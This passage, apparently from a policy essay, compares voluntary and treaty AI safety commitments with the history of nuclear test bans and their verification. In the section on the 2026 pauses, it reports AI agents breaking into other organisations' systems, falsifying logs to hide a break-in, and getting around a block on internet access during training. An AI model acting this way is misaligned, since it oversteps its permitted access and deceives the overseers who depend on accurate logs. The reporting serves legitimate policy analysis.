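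He argues more broadly that governments could reduce the difficulties of monitoring AI to ones they have already managed with nuclear weapons, if they prepared in two ways. They would need affordable methods of checking chips without revealing commercial or military secrets to the inspectors. They would also need to start with an incomplete monitoring system that had enough legal authority and experience behind it for them to close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. He considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for inspections of nuclear material, but he warned in 2023 that states cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and would therefore accept less expense.

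Access will probably be a harder problem than cost. A Norwegian seismometer can record a Chinese test without China's permission, but checking what chips are doing usually requires entering the building or attaching equipment to the machines. In the talks of 1958 to 1963, the Soviet Union never offered more than three inspections a year, which the United States considered too few. Without a treaty, an AI monitoring body could therefore collect reports and satellite images from the start, but its inspectors could go only where governments and companies let them in.

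Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. The IAEA began with a narrow remit and got much better powers to look for secret sites in the 1990s, after Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite IAEA inspections. Governments had time to learn from that failure because Iraq did not finish its weapon. If an AI monitoring body also got stronger powers only after a serious failure, someone might already have trained the model that governments feared.

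## Promises on AI made so far, compared with the test moratorium

No binding treaty between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, limits how they develop frontier models. A signed treaty and a monitoring network support the test moratorium, but informal norms on AI have no such support between the two countries. Companies have made most of the promises so far. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents. The United States has also signed a European convention on AI, but that treaty is not in force and largely leaves out the training of new models.

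### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds above which a model's risks were intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

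Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies have published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not done so months after the deadline. Publishing a framework was the easiest of the promises for outsiders to check.

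Most of these frameworks use what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, delaying the model if necessary. A company can therefore keep its promise and continue building more powerful models for years. The closest nuclear precedent is the 1963 treaty, which let governments keep testing underground.

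*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

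Those industries had decades to develop their rules, so low scores are not surprising. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The vague wording is a more serious problem. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Governments disagree about the meaning of the nuclear test ban only when it comes to very small experiments, but a company could dispute the meaning of its AI framework in almost any case that mattered.

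Even a clear promise would be hard for outsiders to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviewers because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own rules. By then, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

Journalists have caught some lapses. Before the Seoul summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The British government responded by welcoming the new commitments from Seoul as "a historic first".

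### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes the May 2025 version, which said the company would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which moved away from a unilateral commitment to stop, according to *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary in The AI Monitor. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

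A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals do not, the rivals will still build the dangerous model, perhaps with fewer precautions. The Joint Chiefs objected to a test moratorium in 1954 on similar grounds.

The AI Monitor replies that a voluntary commitment restrains a company only as long as the company chooses to keep it. A promise to pause would have restrained the company most when competitors were close, and an exception for close competitors removes the promise in that situation. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. If that happened, each company could still truthfully say that it was no more dangerous than the others.

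The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company with close rivals. However, under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies explain the changes publicly. A company that raises its thresholds or redefines its safeguards can claim that this clause allows it.

Anthropic changed its policy openly, as Eisenhower did when he let the American moratorium expire at the end of 1959. He did not resume testing afterwards because he feared blame. A company that resumed dangerous training would face criticism too, but it would have investors and customers who wanted the better model.

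### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their training in 2026 after their systems broke into other organisations' computers. In the largest incident, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

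In August Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks. This type of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In July Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. At the end of August it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

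OpenAI soon stopped again after one of its agents got around a block on internet access during training in September, according to the Press Trust of India. The company paused other training and tool use by its most capable models and set no date for resuming. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up weeks of work in a close race without a law forcing it to. But the companies were responding to failures that had already embarrassed them, so the pauses are weaker evidence that they would stop for a danger that had only been forecast. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. If OpenAI had restarted early, its employees would have known, but outsiders might have had no way to find out.

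### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes and the Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

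The auditor could be the most useful part. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had scored zero for involving internal auditors. An outside auditor with access to training records could detect a broken promise that no satellite or journalist would. The auditor's usefulness would depend largely on who chose it, what it could see and whether it could publish its findings.

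Even if all six companies kept their word, the accord would affect how they supervised their work more than how powerful their models became. It also puts no obligation on Chinese companies. The president could put political pressure on a company that ignored the accord, and the government is an important customer for some of the six. But a president who wanted the companies to move faster could just as easily choose not to apply that pressure.

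### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

Four days before the accord, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "AI Dialogue". The names differ less than they seem to, because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

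Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York in November that the US and China expected to compare ways of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and of keeping humans in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue.

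The public result on AI in Shenzhen was modest. The Korea Times reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good. Their joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, whose text appears in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026), does not mention AI. Trump expected to see Xi again within weeks at the G20 summit in Florida.

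The incident channel is the most concrete part of the arrangement. For it to work, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know about them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

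A government could break this promise by staying silent about an incident. The other government would probably find out only if the incident reached its own networks or became public, as when Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. It could then complain or stop sharing information, but if it stopped sharing, both countries would lose their early warning.

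Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the present US-China relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union, which was also behind, made a similar calculation about nuclear testing in 1961.

### A convention that mostly leaves out training

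The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States and Britain signed that day. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention can enter into force much more easily than the CTBT, which needs ratification by all 44 of the states it names. The convention requires only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so no single country can block it (Council of Europe, 2024). It takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, for those that have ratified it. Since the European Union has already ratified, ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough to bring it into force.

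In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories. Only the European Union had ratified, and China had not signed. The CTBT had made more progress at a similar age, despite its stricter rule for entry into force. Within about three years, 26 of the states whose ratification it requires had ratified. An easier rule isn't enough if governments are in no hurry to ratify.

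Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain the delay. Some governments may need time for parliamentary votes and new domestic rules. Others may be wary of the conference of parties, which would interpret the text once the convention was in force and could gradually create shared expectations. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign improve their reputation somewhat and do not yet have to change much at home.

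Even if the United States and China ratified the convention, it would not limit frontier training. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training happens before release, so it would usually fall under this exclusion. For private companies outside government work, each party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures".

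Critics have concentrated on these gaps. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the security exemption as a blanket one that covers both private and public bodies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect. According to SecurityWeek, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law thinks the obligations are so broad and qualified that they may be hard to enforce. These objections matter a great deal to anyone hoping to use the convention as a test ban for AI, but less for its main purpose, which includes protecting people from unfair automated decisions by public offices.

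Each party would appoint its own independent overseers and report to the conference within two years of joining. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no international inspectors, and a party could announce its withdrawal at any time.

### How the promises compare

| Promise | Who made it | What would break it | Who would notice | What would follow |
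|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Publishing no framework, or building a model that exceeds the company's own risk threshold | Anyone, for a missing framework; often only the company, for a threshold | Criticism, and possibly a fine in California |
| Anthropic's pledge before February 2026 | One company | Training or releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Employees and any reviewers the company hired | Criticism |
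| Pauses of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic separately | Resuming before meeting the company's own conditions | Mainly employees | Criticism |
| White House accord | Six companies | Failing to set up the promised controls or audits | The auditor, if it had enough access | Political pressure |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Hiding a serious incident | The other government, if the incident reached it | Distrust, or an end to the exchange |
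| Council of Europe convention | No state is bound yet; signatories must not defeat its purpose | Once in force, failing to protect rights in the uses it covers | National overseers and other parties | Negotiation |

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic most resemble the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, because each company announced its own terms and could end its pause whenever it chose. But the three governments halted weapons programmes that were working, partly to get their rivals to stop as well, whereas the companies were fixing faults in their own systems. An airline does something similar when it grounds its aircraft after an accident, and people expect it to resume flying them once it has found the fault.

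The US–China dialogue resembles the scientists' talks in Geneva in the summer of 1958, before the moratorium began. Those talks had a clear use, since the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. American and Chinese officials have so far agreed to compare safety practices, but have not said whether the results could lead to a limit on AI.

In legal form, the Council of Europe convention is the AI promise closest to the present test ban, because it has been signed and places a legal duty on its signatories but has not entered into force. But the test ban's signatories built an organisation and a monitoring network before entry into force, while the convention's institutions will start work only when it takes effect. The five recognised nuclear powers have also refrained from declared tests for thirty years, whereas no AI promise so far has made the leading developers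 give up a whole category of frontier work for even one year.

Companies' promises on AI do not closely match the restraint of either period. A government that declared a moratorium controlled its own weapons programme, but a company's promise does not bind its government, which could train a model itself or pay a different company to do it. The promise also does not bind competitors, and a company that keeps its word can lose staff and customers to one that makes no promise.

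Companies are subject to law, which could make their promises stronger than those of states. Nobody can fine Russia for ending its moratorium, but California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, much as Guzman would expect from anyone who might later be the violator. A legislature could address this by writing the minimum standards itself, but it could not impose them on foreign developers that do no business under its laws. Restraint by American and Chinese companies together would therefore still depend on both governments.
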